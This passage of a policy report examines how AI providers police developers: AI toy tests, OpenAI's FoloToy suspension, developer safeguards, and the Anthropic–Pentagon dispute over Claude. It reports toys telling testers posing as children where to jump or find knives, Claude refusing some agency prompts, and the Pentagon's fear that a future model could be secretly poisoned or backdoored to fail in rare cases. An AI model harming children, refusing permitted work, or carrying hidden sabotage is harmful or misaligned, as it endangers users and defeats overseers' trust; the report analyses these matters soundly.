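AFP reported that, according to FoloToy's website, Kumma now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform the Chinese company ByteDance owns. But the portal where owners choose a model also listed two versions of OpenAI's new GPT-5.1. In *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, Landymore took this as a sign that the suspension was over, though neither OpenAI nor FoloToy confirmed it.

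The headline was probably premature. When PIRG returned to the subject in March 2026, FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1, but OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked. Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* offers several possible explanations: FoloToy's claim may have been false, or the company may have opened an account under another name or used one of OpenAI's open-weight models. In the last case, the GPT-5.1 label would still have been wrong, because GPT-5.1 is not open-weight.

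FoloToy could also have reached an OpenAI model through an intermediary, as ByteDance has done through Microsoft, but there is no evidence that FoloToy did so. The Coze claim doesn't establish whether FoloToy used an OpenAI model, because Coze is a platform and its name doesn't identify the underlying model.

Toymakers' claims about which models their toys use are poor evidence. NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* reports that PIRG found more than 20 toys whose sellers claimed to use OpenAI's systems, but some sellers misspelled the names of OpenAI's products or claimed to use both OpenAI's and Google's. OpenAI is much better placed to know whether FoloToy had access, and it said FoloToy had none. But it is unclear whether OpenAI could have recognised FoloToy if it used a different account.

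The suspension didn't keep the bear off the market for long, whichever model it was running on. A developer whose product already supports several models can replace a supplier in days. A suspension does much more harm if the product depends on one model, or if other suppliers hear about it and also refuse to serve the developer.

### Who detected the violation

PIRG detected the violation by buying Kumma, an AI teddy bear, and talking to it. OpenAI acted within about a day of PIRG publishing its findings. OpenAI told Fox Business, for *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*, that it monitors and enforces its rules for every developer that uses its API. There is no public sign that OpenAI's monitoring had detected the violation before PIRG did.

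The model provider might have been expected to notice this violation, because GPT-4o produced the sexual conversations and their text must have reached whoever was running the model. If FoloToy's instructions told the model to act as a child's teddy bear, sexual content alongside those instructions should have looked alarming. But OpenAI's published escalation process covers GPT-5 and later models, so it may not have applied to Kumma. OpenAI may also have seen only a few such conversations among a great many innocent ones.

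One case can't show how often OpenAI's monitoring works. If OpenAI suspends a developer after an automated alert, the public usually won't hear about it, whereas a consumer group has every reason to publicise what it finds. But the case shows that outside testing can catch what the provider missed, without access to the provider's records. Testing a children's toy takes about $99 and some time. A company's internal software would be much harder to test this way.

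### Anthropic and Google on products for children

Some of the main model providers' rules for children's products are much easier to enforce than others. Google bars developers from using its AI in services aimed at under-18s or likely to attract them. OpenAI and Anthropic allow such products but require developers to protect the children who use them.

Google could enforce its ban by reading advertisements. A company that sells a plush toy for five-year-olds breaks the rule if the toy really runs on Google's Gemini, however well the toy behaves. To establish a violation of its own rules, OpenAI generally needs to know what the toy said or what safeguards it lacked. Yet PIRG found five toys whose sellers claimed to use Google's systems, according to NBC News. Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* names BubblePal and Miko among the toys using Gemini. Google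 didn't reply to NBC News' request for comment, so it is unclear whether it had investigated any of them.

PIRG also tested how easily a toymaker could get access to models. It signed up with several providers as "PIRG AI Toy Inc." OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card, Landymore reports, so a toymaker that lost its account might open another. Only Anthropic asked how PIRG planned to use the model and whether the product was for minors.

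Anthropic's question was better than none, but PIRG still built a simulated teddy bear on Anthropic's platform. It also built one on Google's and one on OpenAI's, and each took less than 15 minutes. NBC News found that Anthropic never showed its extra guidelines on products for minors to developers who signed up as individuals rather than organisations. Developers' answers could still be useful later. A provider can test the products of developers who say they are building for children, or monitor their traffic more closely, and a developer who lied on the form will find it harder to call a violation an accident.

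### Notice and appeals

OpenAI sends its warnings to the developer. An end user whose safety identifier is blocked sees only what the app displays, which might be an explanation or just "something went wrong". OpenAI can't write to that user because it has only a code for them, not an email address.

A blocked user may also be unable to regain access. OpenAI says in its guide that it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier. If it wrongly blocks a student who was writing about anthrax for a biology class, the tutoring company could investigate, decide the student is innocent and assign a new identifier. But a dishonest developer would do the same to help a banned user, and OpenAI asks developers to stop blocked users from returning. An honest developer would therefore want OpenAI's agreement first, and the guide gives no procedure for getting it.

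Organisations have somewhat better options. Under the cybersecurity rules, a developer that thinks OpenAI has wrongly limited its access can ask support to restore it before the seven days are up. OpenAI doesn't promise to reply by any deadline, so its answer could arrive after the suspension has ended. A tutoring company, for example, could be suspended for the whole week before exams.

Clause 8.2 of the services agreement commits OpenAI to cooperate in restoring access once it has verified that the customer has "resolved the condition requiring suspension". A developer suspended by mistake has no such condition to resolve, and the clause contains no separate process for showing that OpenAI was wrong.

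Such a developer could pursue a formal dispute by filling in a form, trying to settle informally for up to 60 days, and then going to arbitration, a private process that replaces a lawsuit. Even if it won, it normally couldn't recover lost profits, probably its largest loss, because the agreement excludes them. Switching to another model would make more sense for most small developers.

It is hard to tell how often providers suspend developers by mistake. OpenAI admits that its cybersecurity checks may flag legitimate work, but there seems to be no well-documented public case of a developer losing its account this way. The lack of cases is only weak evidence that mistakes are rare, because arbitration is private and clause 10 of OpenAI's services agreement forbids either side from making public statements about their relationship without written permission. A developer that complained online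 about a wrongful suspension might therefore be breaking its contract. Read literally, the clause would also cover OpenAI's own announcement that it had suspended FoloToy, although OpenAI may have had permission or different terms with that customer.

### What providers disclose about enforcement

The latest Foundation Model Transparency Index, from December 2025, includes one question about the methods a company uses to enforce its usage policies and another about whether it publishes enforcement statistics. A separate question covers the reporting of misuse incidents.

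The overall scores range from 14 out of 100 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM, but they are weak evidence about enforcement in particular. Wan and colleagues report that OpenAI earned points that Anthropic missed on only two questions, one about rewards for finding flaws and one about data retention. Anthropic therefore did at least as well as OpenAI on both enforcement questions. It may have disclosed more, or the two companies may have done equally well or equally badly.

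For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues also dropped the earlier questions about whether companies justify their enforcement decisions and allow appeals, replacing them with the question on statistics and one on regional differences in policy. Statistics are worth having, but a company can now apparently earn every point for its usage policy without telling a suspended developer how to appeal.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to prepare their own transparency reports in 2025, down from 74% the year before. Researchers had to gather the information on Anthropic themselves, so a low mark might sometimes mean they missed something.

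A 2026 review by Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, used more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to examine how 13 model providers report the effects of their models, including incidents and policy violations. The review found that the public knows more than ever about how people use AI but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are (Smith, 2026, *Report on foundation model impacts released*).

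Outsiders could learn only a little about how well providers police developers from the number of banned accounts, because one account might belong to a swindler who opens ten a day and another to a developer with a million users. They would need separate figures for developers and end users, along with how the provider learned of each violation and how many appeals succeeded. OpenAI has given few details even in the widely reported FoloToy case. It confirmed the suspension and later said it was still in force, but did not explain how FoloToy could keep advertising OpenAI's models.

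## What developers and end users are expected to do

OpenAI used to check applications before they launched. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) shows that from October 2022 developers could launch without waiting for approval. Two weeks later OpenAI stopped making them register their applications and said it would look for violations with automated and manual monitoring. The company that builds an app is now responsible for most of the work of keeping it within the rules.

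OpenAI has since partly brought back prior approval. Since 20 November 2026, anyone who runs a "model-access intermediary", a service that gives other people direct access to OpenAI's models, has needed the company's approval first. A router like OpenRouter appears to fit that description. The rule exempts applications that only use the models to power their own features, such as a tutoring app.

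### What providers require and what they recommend

Anthropic's *I’m planning to launch a product using the Claude API* describes customers as a second line of defence behind the company's own safety features. Only some of what Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their customers is compulsory.

| Safeguard | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people they are talking to an AI | Required for consumer chatbots | No separate rule in the usage policy, which does ban deceit |
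| Involving a professional in personal advice | Required in legal, medical and some financial matters | Required where the advice needs a licence |
| Human review of high-stakes decisions | Required, except for some decisions in the person's favour | Required |
| Protecting minors | Mostly recommended until Anthropic asks for it | Required, but the developer chooses the method |
| Filtering inputs and outputs | Recommended | Recommended |
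| Making users log in | Recommended | Recommended |
| Sending a code for each user | Optional | Recommended |

The disclosure rule is the easiest to follow. Anthropic accepts a notice at the start of each chat or a label in the product's interface, and anyone can check for either by opening the app.

The rule on advice requires much more. Before a "high-risk" recommendation reaches the person it concerns, a qualified person with the authority to change it must review it. The recipient must also be told that AI was involved. Anthropic lists 11 areas where this applies, including law, medicine, credit, housing and employment. General information is exempt, so a Claude-based app can explain the law on deposits to a tenant without review. But if the app advises the tenant to withhold rent over a broken boiler, someone with legal training must review that advice first. A chatbot that gives the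 public instant, personal legal advice therefore can't comply, however good its answers are. Anthropic would struggle to enforce this rule, because it can see the advice but not whether a lawyer read it.

OpenAI asks only for "appropriate involvement" by a licensed professional, and only where the advice requires a licence. A company could argue that a lawyer who designs the instructions and reads a sample of the answers is involved enough. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) prohibit medical advice altogether.

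The rules on decisions cover some uses of AI in schools. Marking ordinary homework isn't on Anthropic's list, but grading an essay exam that determines who graduates is, and so is deciding that a student cheated. The tutoring company can build a screen where a teacher approves each decision, but it can't make the teacher read what is on it.

Developers are also responsible for agents, which are programs that let a model take actions such as sending emails or making purchases. Anthropic holds whoever builds or deploys an agent responsible for what it does through browsers and connected systems. Google makes the developer "solely responsible" and forbids automatically bypassing requests for human confirmation. If a marketing agent picks 50,000 strangers from the web and emails them all, the developer is responsible even though the model chose the recipients.

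Anthropic's rules for products serving minors are less clear. Its usage policy says that these products "must" comply with separate guidelines, but those guidelines mostly say that organisations "should" adopt safeguards such as age checks, content filters and monitoring. Organisations must tell users about the AI and obey child privacy law. For the other safeguards, Anthropic says it will audit organisations periodically and may ask those with high violation rates to adopt any they lack. An organisation that refuses can lose its account. Many of these safeguards therefore seem to become compulsory only after an organisation has had a high violation rate, even though Anthropic says in *Child safety guidance for developers* that it "requires" them.

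OpenAI mostly regulates results. For example, it forbids exposing minors to sexual or graphic content or promoting dangerous challenges to them, and leaves developers to work out how to comply. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers optional, ready-made rules that developers can load into a free filtering model. The rules cover six areas, including romantic role-play and harmful body ideals.

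The remaining advice is similar at both companies. OpenAI suggests that developers test their products by attacking them, limit how much users can type, and give users a way to report problems. A menu of fixed choices is safer than an open text box, but it would work poorly for a tutoring product. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* recommends warning, slowing down or suspending users who repeatedly break the rules, and having people review what the filters flag.

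There is a decent case for leaving most of this optional, since a recipe app needs far fewer safeguards than a companion app for teenagers. But developers then can't know in advance whether they have done enough.

Cloud platforms also have expectations. AWS's *Designing trust and safety into Amazon Bedrock powered applications* tells customers to acknowledge an abuse report within 24 hours, investigate, fix the problem and report back. AWS sends a small sample of prompt IDs and expects the customer to look for a wider pattern, because one user's abuse may reveal a weakness that others can exploit. Customers that never turned on logging will have few records to investigate.

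### Identity, age, purpose and context

Both companies justify leaving so much to developers by citing what developers know about their own products. Anthropic calls developers "best positioned" to deal with risks in their products because they control the design, the user base and the flow of content. OpenAI says developers are "best positioned" to understand those risks.

Age is the clearest example of information that a developer may have and the model provider may lack. OpenAI applies extra safeguards for teenagers in its own products, relying partly on what users enter at sign-up and on parental controls. When a request comes through the API, the user has signed up with the developer instead. A tutoring company knows that a login belongs to a class of ten-year-olds, but the model provider receives only a question about fractions that an adult could have written.

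Developers can also find out a user's purpose and context. A teacher who asks for a bullying scene may want it for a school play, and the tutoring company can ask. The company can also compare requests with its product's purpose. It doesn't need a sophisticated filter to notice that something is wrong when someone uses a fractions tutor to write 300 bank emails.

But a developer can avoid learning about its users by skipping the age question at sign-up, or by labelling a product for an age group that plainly isn't its market. Common Sense Media, a US organisation that reviews media and technology for families, found cuddly AI toys labelled 13+ whose advertising featured children aged three to eight. The developer also can't see how people misuse the same model in thousands of other apps, as the provider can.

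### Tests of AI toys

A company that makes a talking rabbit for three-year-olds must know that its users are young children, so toys are a fair test of what developers do with what they know about their users.

Common Sense Media (2026) tested three AI toys in January: Grem, Bondu and Miko 3. CapRadio (2026) reported that the testers set the accounts to ages 6 to 13. All three toys had safeguards for sensitive topics, yet 27% of their outputs were unsuitable for children. Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) describes how a tester posing as a child asked Miko 3 for a good place to jump from. The toy suggested the roof or a window and added a warning to be safe. Bondu told a tester where to find dangerous objects and chemicals at home. It advised asking a grown-up before touching sharp things but didn't treat the question as a possible sign of self-harm.

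The 27% figure comes from testers who were trying to get bad answers, so a child playing normally would probably hear far fewer of them. The roof answer is still alarming, because a child could easily ask that question.

In November 2026 PIRG published tests of seven chatbot toys, which Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) summarises. Two of them, the $120 GoLabs AI Panda and Alilo's Smart AI Bunny, talked explicitly about sex and helped testers find hazardous household objects, with the panda giving a ten-point list of places to look for knives. Both toys' filters became less reliable as conversations went on, so a developer that tests only short chats could miss the problem.

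Alilo markets its bunny for children as young as three, and the toy had also failed PIRG's test the year before. The company said then that it was conducting a "rigorous and detailed" review. FoloToy's Kumma bear, which lost its access to OpenAI's models after the 2025 test, now cut off inappropriate conversations even in long chats. Kumma's improvement shows that a small toymaker can do better, but it is unclear whether the suspension caused it, because FoloToy had also faced bad publicity and stopped its own sales for a while.

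NBC News ran its own test on a plush cat, the Contixo AI Pixie-Paw. The reporters easily got it to describe historical atrocities in graphic detail, including gang rape and executions, according to *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026).

This evidence does not establish which model provider's rules the toymakers broke, because sellers' claims about their models are unreliable. If Miko runs on Google's Gemini, as Gadget Review reported, its maker was breaking Google's ban on products for under-18s regardless of what the toy said. Evidence from toys is also of limited use for judging companion apps for adults or software for schools, whose makers have different customers and face different risks.

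### When policing pays

Suppose a developer cares only about money. It will police its users when

*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance of getting caught in a given year if it does nothing, *L* is what it loses if that happens, and *C* is the yearly cost of policing.

A hypothetical toymaker's product depends on one model. Filters, monitoring and a part-time reviewer would cost the company $40,000 a year. Without them, it has a 10% chance of being caught and losing its access to the model, which would cost it $600,000. The expected loss is $60,000, so the safeguards are worth their cost. They would not be if that chance fell below about 6.7% ($40,000 divided by $600,000).

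If the toymaker can switch to another company's model in a few days, losing access costs it only some engineering time and a week's sales, say $80,000. The expected loss drops to $8,000, and policing saves money only if the chance of getting caught is above 50%. No provider is likely to catch half of all careless developers in a year. FoloToy had its bear back on sale about two weeks after OpenAI suspended it, so the invented $80,000 figure may be close for products that already support several models.

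The simple expression also assumes that policing works perfectly. If policing only lowers the chance of getting caught from *p* to *q*, the developer polices when (*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C*.

| Invented case | Risk without policing | Risk with policing | Loss | Yearly saving | Worth $40,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on one model | 10% | 4% | $600,000 | $36,000 | No |
| Can switch models | 10% | 4% | $80,000 | $4,800 | No |
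| Main retailer drops the toy | 5% | 1% | $1,500,000 | $60,000 | Yes |

In the first row, the filter isn't worth buying, even though it prevents more than half of the suspensions. It is worth buying in the last row, despite the lower risk, because the toymaker can't get its shelf space back by changing models.

A recent case resembles the last row. *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026) reports that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's withdrew the toys PIRG had flagged in its November report. More than 155 child safety groups and experts then asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI toys. By early December Amazon had removed products from at least eight brands, including Miko, Curio, GoLabs and Alilo, and said that sellers of AI toys must get prior approval and meet extra safety and privacy requirements. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella,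 2026) also quotes a campaigner who said Amazon had missed a few toys.

For a toymaker in the holiday season, being dropped by Amazon is probably a far bigger loss than a suspended API account. Whether that threat encourages toymakers to police their toys depends on what Amazon does next. If a retailer drops careful and careless toymakers alike, policing doesn't change their risk. If approval depends on how the toy behaves in a long conversation, toymakers need a good filter to be stocked.

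Providers can change the numbers too. They already lower *C* by giving away filters, though the larger costs are probably staff time and the customers who leave when an app requires a login or blocks a harmless question. Safety identifiers, the codes that let a provider block one user instead of a whole app, protect innocent users, but they also reduce the developer's loss when a user misbehaves, which gives the developer less reason to catch that user first. OpenAI preserves some of that incentive by warning that the whole organisation can still lose access after repeated violations.

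The expression includes harm to a child only if someone makes the developer pay for it. Lawsuits can do that, as can the developer's promise to cover the provider's legal costs.

### Sanctions on end users

End users agree to the developer's terms, which may or may not repeat the model provider's rules. Some of those rules would surprise users. Anthropic's policy forbids erotic chats and, since November, sustained and needless cruelty toward its models. OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing" without defining it. Read literally, the ban could cover a parent who asks a toy alarming questions to see how it responds, and perhaps PIRG's researchers.

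Anthropic reserves the right to warn users and to slow, limit, suspend or end their access. It also says that triggering one of its automatic blocks doesn't by itself mean that someone broke the policy, so a sensible developer wouldn't ban a user over one refused question. In another company's app, the developer, rather than Anthropic, usually warns the user or closes the account.

Anthropic prohibits people from evading a ban by opening a new account or using an existing one, but this rule can be enforced only if someone recognises the person. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, in its advice on child abuse material, suggests banning offenders by username, email address and device ID, and watching for those who come back. A determined person can change all of these, or move to another app built on the same model, where the developer knows nothing about them.

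A ban therefore sets a user back by roughly the effort of opening another account, which takes a few minutes if the app asks only for an email address. OpenAI suggests linking logins to an existing account such as Gmail or LinkedIn, and says that requiring a credit card or ID card reduces the risk further. Each step also drives away some honest users. A ban most affects people who can have only one account, such as a student with a school login or an employee with a work one, while the phishing user with a false name loses almost nothing. These single-account users are easy to identify and mostly not very dangerous.

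### Where criminal law takes over

Criminal law applies to the person, so users can't escape it by opening a new account. It also doesn't depend on what anyone agreed to at sign-up. The user who used the marketing app for phishing committed fraud whether or not the app's terms mentioned it.

Usage policies are most closely tied to criminal law on child sexual abuse material. US platforms that actually know of apparent material of this kind must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), as Anthropic reminds developers. The duty covers the developer's own platform, and Anthropic and OpenAI also make reports. OpenAI advises including as much information as possible to help identify the suspect, such as IP addresses and device IDs. A model provider often doesn't have these for a developer's users, so the developer's report may be more useful.

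The duty depends on actual knowledge, and US law doesn't require platforms to search for the material, so a developer that never looks may never have anything to report. Developers generally have no duty to report most other crimes, so one that discovers a phishing scheme can close the account and tell nobody. Police would then hear about the scheme only from a victim, who wouldn't know which app produced the fake bank email.

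Much of what usage policies forbid is legal. For example, OpenAI bans academic dishonesty, but no prosecutor will pursue a student who has a chatbot write an essay. The tutoring company that provides the chatbot can close the student's account, and the school can fail the essay even though it has no contract with OpenAI.

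## When a powerful end user rejects the rules: Claude, Palantir and the Pentagon

A small developer usually has to accept a model provider's rules. In early 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, rejected Anthropic's rules and then barred Claude from its systems. Anthropic sued, and the court record shows how little a model provider can see or control once its model runs on a classified network.

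### Special terms for the military

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* that Claude was one of the few leading models available for classified work, because agencies could get it through Amazon's Top Secret Cloud and software from the defence contractor Palantir. A model like Claude usually makes up only 10% to 20% of a custom Palantir application. An officer who uses such an application is an end user of Palantir's product, much as a student is an end user of a tutoring app.

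Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the terms of the Pentagon's use of Claude in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. The companies that supplied it had agreed to a special usage policy, which by January 2026 had fewer restrictions than the commercial one. The policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but it always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (roughly, using weapons that choose and attack targets without human control).

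Before March 2026 the Pentagon had not identified any supply chain risk from Anthropic. It gave the company a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. The government later complained that the commercial version of Claude had refused some prompts from a civilian agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this. Looser contract terms alone wouldn't have prevented the refusals, because they came from the model itself.

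### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but not the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He also argued that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

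Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either ban. Anthropic presumably meant this as flexibility, but Michael described it as a demand for an "approval role" in military operations. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted control over operations beyond its usage policy, but that distinction may not matter to a commander who needs permission during an operation.

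On 3 January 2026 US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, while officials monitored the operation on screens that included Claude. Soon after, according to Albergotti, an Anthropic official discussed the raid with a senior Palantir executive at a regular check-in. The executive got the impression that Anthropic disapproved, and told the Pentagon. Anthropic called this account false and said it had discussed the matter with industry partners only in routine talks on "strictly technical matters". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic suggested in court that the episode reflected a misunderstanding.

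It is still unclear what the Anthropic official said. The public account relies largely on a Pentagon official's description of how a Palantir executive understood the remarks. A technical question about Claude's performance could easily sound like criticism, especially from a company known for its objections. Lin noted that the government's record didn't show whether the concern was about competence, morality or something else, and that Michael identified no attempt to stop Claude's use. Before the Pentagon took any action, Amodei told it that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

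On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

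At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March. The same morning Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about a draft contract.

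### What Anthropic could see or switch off

In a memo dated 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change how it behaved during a military operation if the company thought the Pentagon had crossed its red lines. He also feared hidden biases and "backdoors", which are secret ways into software.

Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, told the court that Anthropic can't read the Pentagon's prompts. He said Claude Gov records a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitoring can't block anything. Once a model is running on Pentagon systems, Anthropic can't alter it or shut it down. To change it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and cloud companies test before anyone uses it. Lin concluded that the military usage policy is purely a contractual limit, which Anthropic has no technical means to enforce.

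Ramasamy had an obvious interest in this account, but the government offered no evidence against it and changed its argument. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later his second declaration discussed only the risk from model updates. Government lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern" and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version.

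This argument is harder to dismiss. Anthropic trains each new version, and nobody can fully predict a model's behaviour by inspecting it. Testing would probably catch a model that refused ordinary military requests, but it might miss one trained to fail only in rare circumstances. But the Pentagon decides when to install a new version, so it could keep the old one while it investigated. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, which left only its claim that it trusted Anthropic less than other suppliers.

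### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review designations under one of them, so Anthropic sued both there and in San Francisco. Lin blocked the government's measures in March while her case went on, but the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the other designation. Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August, and the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

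| | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or subvert a national security system | Manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Does it require a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
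| Outcome | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

Lin read Section 3252 as a law against covert acts and hacks, not open disagreement over a contract. She also found that the Pentagon had skipped important safeguards. It had to tell Congress which milder measures it had considered, but its letters didn't discuss any. Its own regulations called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

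Lin held that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech and its right to notice and a chance to respond before losing federal work. The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to forbid military contractors from having any dealings with Anthropic. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and Lin left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude by lawful means.

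Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit majority, had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions but thought them irrelevant under the 2018 law. Anthropic said it had no remote kill switch. Katsas answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny. The majority also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). The majority worried that models "shutting down unexpectedly" could cause military operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

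The majority also excused the lack of advance notice. Anthropic had since received the Pentagon's supporting documents and asked it to reconsider, without success, so earlier notice would not have helped.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. In her view, the 2018 law covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, because it lists "manipulate" alongside words like "sabotage". She did not think it covered a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government disliked. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

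Henderson's reading seems more plausible. Every major model provider trains its models to refuse some requests, so if such training counts as manipulation, the Pentagon could designate almost any provider. The majority's best answer is probably that somebody has to judge which restrictions are dangerous to the military, and that the law gives this job to the defense secretary.

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law, so both rulings can stand. Claude remains barred from the Pentagon's systems, including those that contractors supply, while Lin's ruling blocks the ban across the rest of the government. Contractors may still avoid Claude more widely than they have to. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise them to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

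On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has overturned pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

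### Should a supplier set terms for a military?

Anthropic's argument starts from freedom of contract. The military had used Claude under these two bans for about two years and had other suppliers to choose from. Anthropic also knows a great deal about how its model fails.

Albergotti objects that the maker of a fighter jet might warn the military that the plane becomes unreliable above a certain G-force, but wouldn't demand a guarantee that no pilot will exceed it. The comparison works fairly well for autonomous weapons, because Anthropic's main objection there was that Claude might make mistakes, and a warning would let the Pentagon weigh that risk. It works badly for surveillance, because much of Anthropic's worry was that AI would be too good at it, and the people harmed would be ordinary Americans rather than the customer.

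The Pentagon's strongest argument concerns the length of the supply chain. Military planners worried that they might depend on Palantir's software and then learn during an operation that another company's rules barred them from using it. Albergotti mentions reports that Elon Musk cut off Starlink, a satellite internet service, during a Ukrainian military operation. Musk's company can switch off Starlink, whereas Anthropic can't switch off Claude on a Pentagon system. But Palantir could still interrupt an operation if its lawyers decided that continuing would break its contract with Anthropic.

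This is a good reason for the Pentagon to refuse products with such terms, but a weaker reason to call the supplier a security risk. The government argued that it couldn't use its ordinary purchasing powers to deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor. Lin replied that Michael never raised this problem in his memo, and that the rules already limit subcontracts with companies the government has barred.

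The D.C. Circuit majority was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. It accepted that a "clean break" spared the Pentagon from investigating every possible use of Claude by each of its main contractors. But a clean break also puts pressure on other suppliers. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Hegseth had told Anthropic that the Pentagon's many other vendors had never raised such concerns, and they are probably even less likely to raise them now.

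### Relying on Palantir to report violations

If an agency had used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans in 2025, Anthropic couldn't have seen the prompts. It would have had to learn about the surveillance from the agency, a contractor or the press. Palantir would have had little reason to tell Anthropic, because the US government is its customer and, on principle, it doesn't try to control how the government uses its technology.

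The ban works better when a contractor asks for permission first, but a contractor that means to ignore the ban has no reason to ask. Albergotti reports that some contractors working with federal law enforcement asked Anthropic to allow certain tasks, including surveillance of US citizens, and that Anthropic refused.

In the reported conversation about Maduro, Palantir told the Pentagon about Anthropic's concerns. Michael's memo then cited Anthropic's questions about the operation as evidence that the company was hostile. A provider that can't see how a customer uses its model may damage its relationship with that customer just by asking the contractor about it. Even if the Anthropic official's question was purely technical, other providers now have a reason to be careful about asking such questions.

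If Anthropic had confirmed a violation, it couldn't have shut down the copy of Claude already in use. It could only have brought a claim against the contractor or withheld the next version. Cutting off a marketing app takes effect immediately, but withholding a new model from the Pentagon would have left the old one running and supported the fear that Anthropic might abandon the military when it disagreed with an operation. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon broke either ban, but that is weak evidence that it complied, because Anthropic had no way to check.

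Because a contractual ban is hard to enforce, Anthropic could train Claude to refuse the forbidden uses and depend less on contractors. These refusals would probably be unreliable, since an analyst can split surveillance into requests that look harmless. The D.C. Circuit majority also treated this kind of built-in restriction as a supply chain risk, which may give the Pentagon grounds to exclude the company.

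A government inspector with the right clearance could review the prompts with the highest Claude Gov risk scores and tell Anthropic only whether they broke the rules. The Pentagon would have to agree, and the contract would still need to contain the bans. Under an "all lawful uses" contract, the inspector could look only for illegal uses, and Amodei objected that the law doesn't adequately cover AI surveillance.

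## How card payment networks police merchants

Visa and Mastercard have long enforced rules on merchants they don't deal with directly. Like model providers, they work through other companies, but they can also fine those companies, which gives the companies a strong reason to police the merchants.

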